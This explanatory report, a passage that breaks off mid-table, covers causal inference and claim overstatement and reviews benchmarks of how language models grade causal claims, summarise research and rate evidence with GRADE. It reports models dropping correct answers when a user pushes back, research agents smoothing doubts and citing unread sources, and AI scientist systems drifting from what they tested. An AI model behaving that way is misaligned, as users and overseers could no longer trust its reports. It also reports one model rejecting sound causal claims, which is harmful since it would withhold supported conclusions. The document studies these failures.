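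- Collider bias comes from holding fixed a common effect of two things, which can link them even if they are unrelated. Chang gives the example of a company that interviews only candidates with top grades or experience at a startup. Suppose 100 applicants divide evenly into those with both, only grades, only experience, and neither. Among the 75 interviewed, half of those with top grades have startup experience, compared with all of those without top grades. High grades seem to go with less experience, although the two are unrelated among all applicants.

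Selection bias often works through a collider, as it does in the interviews. An analyst with complete data can create the same false link by adjusting for a collider.

### What makes a causal conclusion reasonable

If a lottery decides who gets drug X, nothing about the patients influences their treatment, so the groups will differ in severity, age and every unmeasured trait only by chance. The trial still has to be large enough, most patients have to follow their assigned treatment, and researchers have to count deaths the same way for everyone. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) points out that efficient designs can also reintroduce confounding. For example, if a lottery assigns the drug to one of two wards, the drug's effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the wards. Reviewers check many of these points with risk-of-bias tools.

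When treatment isn't assigned at random, researchers can adjust for common causes of treatment and outcome. They should generally not adjust for colliders or for mediators, the steps through which the treatment acts. If drug X works by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure on day three would hide part of its benefit.

Several things must hold before the adjusted comparison, 17.5% against 25%, shows what the drug does.

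- Among equally ill patients, nothing else that affects survival influenced who got the drug. This fails if doctors preferred to treat younger patients.
- Doctors recorded severity before treatment and measured it well enough. If the sickest of the severe cases got the drug, two categories are too coarse and the drug is better than it looks.
- Both severity groups contain treated and untreated patients, as they do here.
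- "Drug X" means much the same treatment for everyone, and treating one patient doesn't affect another's survival.
- Researchers follow both groups from comparable starting points. If doctors gave the drug on day three, patients who died before then would count as untreated, making the drug look protective.

The table confirms only that both groups contain treated and untreated patients. Researchers cannot test the data for a common cause they never measured, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. One such measure is the E-value, which *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) had language models work out for published observational studies. For drug X, the risk ratio is 17.5/25, or 0.7. Its inverse is 1.43, and the formula gives

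> E-value = 1.43 + √(1.43 × 0.43) ≈ 2.2

A hidden trait could explain the whole benefit if, after adjustment for severity, it were related to both treatment and survival by a factor of 2.2. Weaker links to both would not be enough, although factors of about 1.4 could make the confidence interval include no effect. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the death rate by four to six. Another trait strong enough to matter is therefore quite possible, so the grade for "drug X lowers mortality" should stay moderate.

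The same reasoning can make a causal conclusion much stronger. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues considered the suggestion that some hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so a trait that explained the whole gap would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. A grader who rejects every causal claim that lacks a randomised trial would have rejected the claim that smoking causes lung cancer.

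Natural experiments use an accident or rule that separates treatment from patients' other traits. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) tests whether systems can identify three such designs, along with ordinary adjustment, in real datasets. The examples here are imaginary.

| Design | Drug X example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Mortality falls from 24% to 18% at a hospital that adopts the drug and from 22% to 20% at one that does not. The estimated effect is −4 points. | Both hospitals would have improved equally without the drug, and nothing else changed at only one of them. |
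| Regression discontinuity | Patients with a severity score of 50 or more get the drug. Researchers compare patients just above and just below 50. | Doctors don't nudge scores over the line, and no other treatment starts at 50. The result applies near the cut-off. |
| Instrumental variable | A lottery sends reminders about the drug to half the doctors. They give it to 60% of patients, against 20% for the other doctors, and mortality is 21% against 24%. Dividing −3 points by 0.4 gives −7.5. | The reminder affects survival only through the drug and puts no doctor off prescribing it. The result applies to patients whose treatment depended on the reminder. |

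Researchers can check some of these assumptions in part. If the two hospitals' mortality rates moved together for years before one adopted the drug, the assumption of a shared trend is more believable. That assumption is about what would have happened without the drug, so the grader still has to judge how plausible it is.

### Can models find the flaw without a hint?

An early test, Corr2Cause, gave models a list of correlations and asked whether a causal relation followed. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, found that 17 models performed close to chance. Training on similar items raised scores greatly, but the trained models failed when the researchers renamed variables or reworded the questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 66% without such training and 84% with a four-stage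 procedure, compared with 33% for the best earlier model. Corr2Cause mainly tests deduction from stated correlations, whereas a grader of Study A has to think of severity first.

Du and colleagues measured how much hints help language models answer causal questions. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox and selection bias, each with five simulated datasets and five versions of a question. The easiest version may name the confounder and tell the model to adjust for it, while the hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Of ten models, o4-mini scored highest, with 61% of the available points on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. Letting it write and run code raised its score on the hardest questions to 33%. Some of the drop may reflect the easy versions' instructions on what to report, such as confidence intervals, but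 readers of a real paper don't get those hints either.

In another of their tests, the data showed that a drink was either beneficial or harmful, and the drink was named either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name every time, calling UltraSugar harmful even when the data showed a benefit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases and called the drink beneficial at least once when the data showed harm. All three models are well behind those in use in late 2026.

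In Chen and colleagues' CausalGame, 30 models ran experiments before settling on a drone design. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a survival rate of 68%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written explanation, so most successful designs apparently came from trial and error, which a grader who looked only at survival would have missed.

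### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adapted a task that psychologists use to study false beliefs about causes. Models read lists of 20 to 100 patients showing who took a medicine and who recovered, and rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In each of the 1,000 lists, the recovery rate was the same with and without the medicine.

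| Model | Median rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as a causal illusion, which is too strict. With ten patients in each group and 40% recovering in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −43 to +43 points, so the data hardly rule out an effect. Some of the medicines were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and there is good reason to rate those as effective. But the models rated invented medicines at least as highly, so this doesn't justify their ratings. A median of 75.7 is hard to defend on any reading. However, all three models are now old, and the study included no medicines that worked in the data, so it can't show whether the models would have rated those higher.

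Chang's benchmark, CausalT3, tests for both errors. Ten graduate students with some training in causal inference labelled 454 short cases, including some where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In one of these, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. Whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it depends on what else could have switched it on. At the simplest level, where a causal claim rests on an observed association, the models mostly didn't accept bad claims.

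| Model | Warranted claims accepted | Unwarranted claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku denied that striking a match had caused it to light, because oxygen and the chemistry of the match head were also necessary. By that standard, almost nothing would count as a cause. A hospital that relied on such a grader would miss effective treatments, which can lead to as many deaths as adopting ineffective ones.

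Models also abandoned correct answers about interventions when Chang told them that their answer might not be accurate and asked them to rethink. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. Chang's paper is inconsistent about what happened when the user instead argued for the flawed reasoning. Its summary describes many reversals, but its results section describes almost none for most models.

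The counterfactual results also need caution. Chang reports that GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of invalid claims, against 75% for GPT-4-Turbo, and attributes the low rate to GPT-5.2 answering "conditional" 92% of the time. The confidence intervals for the 20% and the 92% both assume 100 answers. But if 92 of those answers were "conditional", at most 8 could be rejections, so the two figures can't describe the same answers. Chang made all the model calls by January 2026, so none of these results covers the latest models.

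To repair such errors, Chang proposes an audit in which a second model, without the answer key, reads the first model's reasoning. It checks that the reasoning is complete and consistent, that the final answer follows from it, and that the model hasn't just adopted the user's opinion. If the answer fails, the first model uses the criticism to try again, up to five times. This could catch a model that identifies severity as a confounder but still accepts the claim. But a model that never mentions severity can still pass if it reasons consistently from a false assumption. Chang says the audit made answers more accurate, but the main text gives no before-and-after accuracy figures.

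One of the CausalT3 cases closely resembles Study A. Patients who receive "Drug X" die more often, and doctors typically give it to the sickest. The label for "Drug X causes higher mortality" is "no", on the grounds that the association is spurious. That label goes too far, because a drug given to the sickest patients may also harm them. The evidence neither warrants nor refutes the claim, so "can't tell" is the better answer, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

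### When the user wants a recommendation

Okumura tested whether the framing of a question changes how cautiously a model answers. Each of six scenarios gave a statistic about firms using AI, such as a 15% drop in labour costs, with too little evidence to establish a cause. One version of the prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, and the other asked for management advice. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) answered each version of each scenario ten times, for 480 responses in all. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

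Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of academic answers were cautious, but only 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones were. Most of the cautious practical answers came from a single scenario that asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, which asked for a plan or a way to present one, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura then repeated the practical test, adding a request to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". Afterwards, 73.3% to 100% of answers were cautious.

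The models could evidently name the problems, as they could with the hints in CausalPitfalls. But the academic prompt also mentioned causal relationships, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an academic setting from that of a direct reminder. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90%. The models are the newest in this group of tests, although their developers have since released successors.

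Because no scenario contained good causal evidence, a model that answered every question with "correlation is not causation" and mentioned confounding would have scored 100%. Developers who trained models on this measure alone could end up with more graders like Claude 3.5 Haiku. To avoid this, they would need to add scenarios with good causal evidence, such as one where a firm randomly chose which teams got the software.

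### Planted flaws and real papers

A short case usually contains everything the grader needs. The CausalT3 version of the drug X case states that doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, while a real paper might mention this only in a table of patient characteristics, or not at all.

Missing information is harder to notice than a stated mistake. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, some of them errors of causal inference. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as a removed statement that the researchers had reported every measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in total, and nobody checked how many were correct among those that didn't identify a planted error.

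Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. The review system in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) caught more than 70% of contradictions planted in the main claims of AI papers. For papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the stated problem in 16%, or 26% under a looser standard. The withdrawn papers came mainly from mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notes were vague, so the difference in difficulty may be smaller than these figures suggest.

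*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison for causal claims. Their system, ARGUS, uses GPT-4o to check difference-in-differences studies against 11 requirements, such as the shared trend in the hospital example. To test it, they wrote a short, sound study and introduced one flaw at a time. ARGUS detected 8 of the 11 flaws and reported no flaws in the sound version.

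On five real economics papers, ARGUS was much more severe than two human annotators, who had agreed on a risk level for each requirement in each paper. It abstained on 22 of the 55 ratings, although both annotators had found relevant evidence for 19 of those. On the other 33, it matched the annotators 8 times and was harsher 25 times. Answering "medium" every time would have matched them on 26 of the 33. Often the system had retrieved a loosely related passage, and GPT-4o treated evidence missing from that passage as missing from the paper. This rarely happened with the short study, where deleting a section left nothing similar to retrieve.

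The problem persisted with a newer model. In a larger set of planted flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 22 that involved rewriting a section to describe a bad design, but it also flagged the sound version in 18 of the 22 comparisons. Its perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it could tell a flawed study from a good one.

The human labels are also an uncertain standard. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.56 before discussing their differences, and many of the requirements applied to the five papers only by analogy. In a related benchmark, *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), four language models labelled 259 economics papers by consensus. A blinded audit of 30 of these papers, weighted towards those on which the models had disagreed, gave a kappa of 0.61 for the research method and only 0.29 for the direction of the effect.

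Tests with planted flaws show whether a model can recognise a known threat, but they also need sound cases to show whether it can judge a study. A better test would use two versions of each full paper, one in which doctors chose who got drug X and one in which patients were assigned at random, with matching changes throughout the text. Each grader should see only one version, because the leading systems in SciClaimEval found the flaw by comparing the two.

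## Is the conclusion stated more strongly than the data allow?

Even an author who knows what a study found can word the conclusion too strongly. The examples here use imaginary studies of drug X to show four common kinds of overstatement.

| Kind of overstatement | What the data show | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| A causal verb for a correlation | Patients given the drug died more often, but doctors chose who got it | Drug X raises mortality |
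| A wider population or setting | In one hospital's trial, men over 70 died less often with the drug | Drug X saves lives |
| A lost qualifier | Mortality fell only at the highest dose | Drug X lowers mortality |
| Certainty where results were mixed | Three trials found a benefit and two found none | Trials have established that drug X works |

Researchers measure overstatement by looking at a claim's wording alone, by comparing the claim with an earlier text that reports the same finding, or by comparing it with the evidence. Only comparison with the evidence can show whether the data allow the claim, but it is the hardest to do reliably.

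### Four levels of wording

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, measured only the wording of conclusions. They trained a language model on 3,061 labelled sentences to sort the sentences of a study's conclusion into four levels of claim strength.

| Level | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "increase", "lead to", or "can" followed by a causal verb | Drug X raises mortality |
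| Conditional causal | "may", "might", "appear to", "probably" | Drug X may raise mortality |
| Correlational | "associated with", "linked with", "predictor" | Drug X was associated with higher mortality |
| None | No claim about a relationship | We need larger studies of drug X |

Wang and Yu then applied a version of the model to 81,132 observational studies in medicine, in which the investigators had not assigned the treatments. In 31.0% of them, the conclusion of the abstract contained at least one causal sentence. For this count, they merged "conditional causal" sentences, such as those saying a treatment "may raise mortality", with correlational ones, because earlier research suggested that general readers have trouble telling the two apart. They had also dropped about 23,000 papers whose conclusions made neither kind of claim. With those papers included, the share would be about 24%.

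Wang and Yu did not assess how strong each study's evidence was, so neither percentage measures how often conclusions were overstated. Some observational designs justify a causal conclusion. The scale can also miss overstatement, as when an author writes that drug X "was associated with" higher mortality and then advises hospitals to stop using it. That advice makes sense only if the drug causes harm, but the conclusion would still count as correlational on the scale.

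Wang and Yu found more causal language in papers with smaller teams, less experienced authors and male last authors, after adjusting for journal, year, study design and several hundred subject headings. The odds of a causal conclusion were about 1.8 times as high for authors in Italy as for authors in the United States. Some of this could reflect differences in the evidence, since subject headings are a rough guide to the quality of a study. Wang and Yu are mostly careful about this, but they write that gender differences in expressing certainty "can fundamentally shape whether research conclusions are framed as causal or correlational". That is a causal claim by their own rule, although their study is observational.

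A scale based on verbs doesn't detect claims that cover too many cases. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks such as medicine and law. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. In their hypothetical example, researchers test a small model, GPT-4o mini, without tools or a reasoning mode, and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The conclusion could be true of stronger models, but the study gives little reason to think so.

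### From the paper to the press release

Exaggeration can also enter after publication. A 2014 *BMJ* study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined how exaggeration in health news relates to exaggeration in academic press releases, and Wang and Yu based their scale partly on that work. Wright's 2022 thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, covers the automatic detection of exaggeration in health press releases. Wright argues that labels of true and false miss the subtle changes common in science journalism, and proposes instead identifying two texts that report the same finding and measuring how the information changed from one to the other.

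A press release would fail this test if it changed "was associated with" to "raises", but it would pass if it copied an overstated abstract word for word. In the same way, an accurate citation of Study A repeats that study's error.

### How RIGOURATE scores a claim

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a paper's claims with the evidence in the same paper. The researchers built their dataset in five steps and released it in January 2026.

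1. They collected 872 papers from two machine-learning conferences with public peer reviews, ICLR and NeurIPS. To reduce noise, they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.
2. Eight language models read each sentence of the abstract and introduction and voted on whether it was a claim central to the paper's contribution. This gave 10,641 claims.
3. The same models picked sentences from the rest of the paper that supported each claim. The five models that can read images also judged figures and tables.
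4. Each model then scored how far the claim's wording went beyond this evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It did so once from the paper alone and once more with each peer review as added context.
5. The researchers kept all the separate scores for training and averaged the scores for each claim in the test set.

In the third step, the models were told to look for sentences that support the claim, so a result that counts against it may never reach the scorer. The method is therefore better suited to finding claims with too little support than claims that omit mixed results.

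To illustrate the scores, James and colleagues took a claim about how a model's internal representations of text move during training and rewrote it at several strengths. The version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and the one beginning "we formally prove" scored 0.85. The evidence stayed the same, so the difference came from the wording. But a scorer that gave a high score to any claim containing the word "prove" would have produced the same result. A fuller test would also keep "we formally prove", add a proof to the paper, and check whether the score fell.

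### Can labels made by models anchor the score?

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on these labels improved the results of every model James and colleagues tested it on. They measured agreement using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.32 to 0.58, while the best models without this fine-tuning reached 0.49. Its average error fell from 0.237 to 0.153, but one of the models without this fine-tuning had an average error of 0.154.

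The target in all these comparisons was the average score of the eight annotating models, one of which was a larger Qwen3-VL model. The gain therefore shows that a small model can learn to predict those models' average score, including its errors.

James and colleagues made three checks on the labels.

The first check was to remove one model at a time from the panel, which changed the average score for a claim by about 0.03 at most. This shows that no single model dominates, but it is weak evidence that the panel is right, because seven of the eight members stay the same each time.

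James and colleagues also measured how the peer reviews, the main source of human judgment in the labels, affected the scores. Adding a review raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. Low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall, which they interpret as calibration. But the same pattern would appear if the models had simply scored each claim twice with some random error, because an extreme first score is usually followed by a less extreme one.

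The third check compared the models' scores with ratings of 30 claims by two people with PhD-level training, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62. The paper doesn't report how well the two raters agreed, so it is unclear whether 0.62 is close to the best possible. The 30 claims also covered the full range of scores. Alpha tends to be higher in such a sample than among ordinary claims, because it is easier to tell a 0.1 from a 0.9 than a 0.3 from a 0.5.

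This justifies using the scores to choose which claims a person should look at first, as James and colleagues recommend. They also warn against rejecting a paper because of a high score. A score of 0.6 still has no fixed meaning. The peer reviews could provide a better reference point if researchers kept them out of the labels and tested whether scores based on the paper alone predict which claims the reviewers called exaggerated.

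### Summaries that are broader than the research

Language models often broaden findings when they summarise them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as when "65% of the treated patients recovered" becomes "drug X helps patients".
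- It used the present tense, as when "drug X lowered mortality" becomes "drug X lowers mortality".
- It recommended an action, as when a finding about drug X becomes advice to prescribe it.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 stated a conclusion more strongly than the data allowed. The language models' summaries of those abstracts did so more often, and prompting the models to avoid inaccuracies usually made this worse.

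| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple prompt | With a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, so all ten models are now old.

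The study used the original text as the baseline and did not assess whether its conclusions were warranted. A summary that repeats an abstract's overstatement therefore counts as faithful, and one that puts a well-established result in the present tense counts as overgeneralised. The baseline also limits how much broadening the method can detect. Of 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, and the number rose only to 91 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. For the medical abstracts, it rose from 20 to 50 with the same model.

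### Research reports with the doubts smoothed out

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett compared claims with evidence for seven newer systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than those documents warrant.

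Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a model searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a second search looks for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. RIGOURATE's search was not designed to find this second kind of evidence. The method then groups the evidence by topic, and a language-model judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

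| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, range over four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 23–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 | 45–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. Some reports combine separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. For example, one report concluded that a very large model would stay fast if it used three techniques that can each reduce computation. Other reports extend a result beyond the conditions of the experiment, or present an open question as settled with a phrase such as "definitively proves". Questions that ask which of two approaches is more promising seem to encourage overstatement, because a system that has to pick a winner tends to drop the qualifications.

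Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, giving the same score 58% of the time and scores within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them almost as often (56% and 93%). This validation is stronger than RIGOURATE's because it measures how well people agree with each other. But that same person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high, so the exact percentages in the table are uncertain.

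The problem arises partly because the systems rarely read the documents they cite. In one set of reports, Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone produced less than half of that reduction.

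One original report on systems that keep learning new tasks advised against permanently freezing the parameters that store old knowledge. The revised report listed freezing among the acceptable methods. Singha Roy and colleagues describe the main message as unchanged, but the revision might well change which method an engineer chooses.

Models can often recognise their own overstatements if asked. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave models 40 research questions drawn from newly accepted papers. When asked whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6-Astra correctly said that 98% had not, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models tended to make the questions sound partly studied by overstating what related papers had established. They recognised most of these overstatements when they separately checked the full texts of those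 papers.

Zyskind then assembled each answer from the model's own judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. This raised GPT-6-Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Across 22 models given the same papers, more capable models judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they wrote. A more capable model may therefore be better at grading overstatement without being more careful in its own writing.

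### Overreach in papers written by AI

Systems that write whole papers can check their numbers with code, which makes the remaining errors easier to see. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that turns a folder of research results into a paper. The system links every number in the text to code that recomputes it. An auditing agent also compares each claim in the draft with the claim ledger, a file that lists what the data support.

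In an audit reported in November 2026, two people checked five finished papers, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single Claude agent. They found that one of 618 numbers was wrong and that five of the 178 sentences making claims claimed more than the study had shown. In one paper, ScientistCrew wrote that wrong training labels lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a broad family of methods, although the study had run only one of them, logistic regression.

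ScientistCrew's auditor approved a similar sentence because it had linked the sentence to a supported claim about logistic regression in the ledger, even though the sentence was worded more broadly than the claim. The same auditor flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the ledger.

Nguyen and Bagci therefore added a list of things the study had not tested. The system now rejects a sentence that uses a term such as "linear classifiers" unless the sentence also names what was tested, presents the term as a limit of the study, or cites other work. With this list, the auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three. It also flagged 21 of the 173 sentences that people had accepted, down from 24, so most of its flags were still false alarms. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the five errors, and acknowledge that the improvement needs testing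 on other papers.

The auditor had done better on planted errors than on real ones, catching all six overstated claims in each of three runs. Several contradicted the paper's own results, such as a claim that a nonsignificant difference was significant. The real errors were subtler, involving a single noun that was too broad.

### Claim drift

A claim can also stop matching its evidence while the research is under way. An AI system may propose an addition to an existing model, build a replacement instead, and then report the result as if it had tested the addition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an unresolved mismatch of this kind "claim drift" in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They check whether the cited sources support the idea, whether the code implements it, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. A typical failure of the last check is crediting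 one component with an improvement shown only for the whole system.

XCIENTIST keeps records that link each claim to its sources, code and experiments. Its developers report "claim drift rates" of 3.6–16.7% for XCIENTIST and 10–100% for three other systems, depending on the task and the type of check. But these rates also count claims that the auditors could not verify because records were missing. Adding up the results of all the checks separates these claims from the ones that the auditors found had drifted.

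| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Confirmed after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) | 4 (1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) | 16 (14%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) | 23 (19%) |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches. A gap appeared when GPT-6-Astra searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims, which means missing records had hidden some real errors. But 135 of the 198 unverifiable claims turned out to be supported, so counting every unverifiable claim as drift overstates the problem.

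These labels are also uncertain. People reviewed 20 of the records and changed six labels, all to "supported". Each system was judged on its own claims, so a system that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

### Well supported but trivial

RIGOURATE gives its best score to any claim that doesn't exaggerate, however weak the claim is. The smoothing score has a similar problem, since a report can avoid smoothing by drawing only obvious conclusions. Weaker claims are easier to support, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. "Drug X raises mortality in every hospital" entails "drug X raises mortality in this hospital", which entails "some patients in this hospital have died". A grader who rewards support alone will prefer the last claim, even though it can be established without a study.

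Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, address this by giving each claim two scores from 1 to 5. The support score measures how well the analysis results back the claim. The discovery value score measures how much the claim adds to a simple first analysis of the same data. A claim counts as high quality only if it scores at least 4 on both.

They used these scores to compare their system, StatefulDiscovery, with four others on 40 datasets. Each system received the data without a question to answer and could run code 40 times per dataset.

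| System | Mean support | Mean discovery value | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 16 of 351 |
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 47 of 381 |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 52 of 250 |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 64 of 261 |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 36 of 387 |

OpenEvolve would rank first by a wide margin on support alone, but it had the fewest high-quality claims. About a fifth of its claims only reported which data were available or checked their format, and most of the rest were simple associations or descriptive statistics.

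StatefulDiscovery produced 23% more high-quality claims overall than SAGA, the runner-up, but SAGA produced more on the computational biology datasets (37 to 33).

Changes to the system show the trade-off more directly. An early version that only recorded patterns in the data averaged 3.52 for support and 2.63 for value. When Chen and colleagues had it also develop competing hypotheses about those patterns, value rose to 3.23 and support fell to 3.18. The full system also judges each hypothesis against the evidence and keeps a written record of what remains unresolved. Without that record, value rose slightly, but support fell from 3.76 to 3.11 and the number of high-quality claims from 64 to 24.

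A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave all these scores. On samples of 120 claims, its rank correlation with the average of two human experts was 0.78 for value and 0.69 for support, while the experts' correlations with each other were 0.86 and 0.81. The gap was larger for support, the score meant to detect overstatement.

Requiring a 4 on both scales is also a crude way to combine them, because a claim that scores 5 for value and 3 for support counts for nothing, the same as a trivial one. Another way is to give a claim credit v if it is true and subtract a penalty c if it is false. With probability p of being true, its expected score is

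> p × v − (1 − p) × c

If the penalty for a false claim is 4, a trivial claim with a value of 1 and a probability of 0.99 scores 0.95. An informative claim with a value of 4 and a probability of 0.8 scores 2.4, and a sweeping one with a value of 5 and a probability of 0.4 scores −0.4. The informative claim scores highest, but the ranking depends on the penalty. If the penalty were 20, as it might be when a hospital is deciding whether to withdraw a drug, the informative claim would score −0.8 and the trivial one 0.79.

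## Can models rate the quality of studies as expert reviewers do?

The strength of a claim such as "drug X lowers mortality" should depend on the quality of the studies behind it. Medical reviewers have written rules for judging that quality, so researchers can compare models with experts who follow the same instructions. Models do well at checking whether a paper reports something, but much less well at judging whether a flaw matters. Experts often disagree about those judgments, which limits how high any model can score.

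### Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) uses four levels of certainty to rate how much reviewers can rely on a whole body of studies for one outcome, such as deaths within 30 days. The definitions in the table follow the review *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, and the matching phrases follow the overview *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

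| Certainty | Where the true effect lies | How to word the finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the estimate, with great confidence | Drug X lowers mortality |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly far from it | Drug X probably lowers mortality |
| Low | Possibly far from the estimate | Drug X may lower mortality |
| Very low | Probably far from the estimate | The effect of drug X is very uncertain |

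The level describes how certain the estimate is, whatever its value. If large, sound trials found that drug X made no difference to mortality, the certainty would be high, but the claim that the drug lowers mortality would have little support.

The starting level depends on study design. Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a series that restates the method, randomised trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to rate the evidence down, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one:

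- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning differences between the results that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, from too few patients or a wide confidence interval;
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

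*Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, an Italian guideline for children, also lists the three reasons to rate evidence up: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and leftover confounding that would have worked against the result. The last applies if doctors gave drug X to sicker patients and those patients still died less often.

Suppose four trials randomly assigned 4,000 patients in total to get drug X or not. Of the 2,000 who got the drug, 320 died (16%), compared with 400 of the other 2,000 (20%). The drug therefore prevented about 4 deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.4.

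| Step | What the reviewers find | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All four studies are randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | 55% of patients were in trials that lost track of many participants | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | The results differ no more than chance would explain | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The patients and doses match the question | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4 fewer deaths per 100 | Moderate or low |
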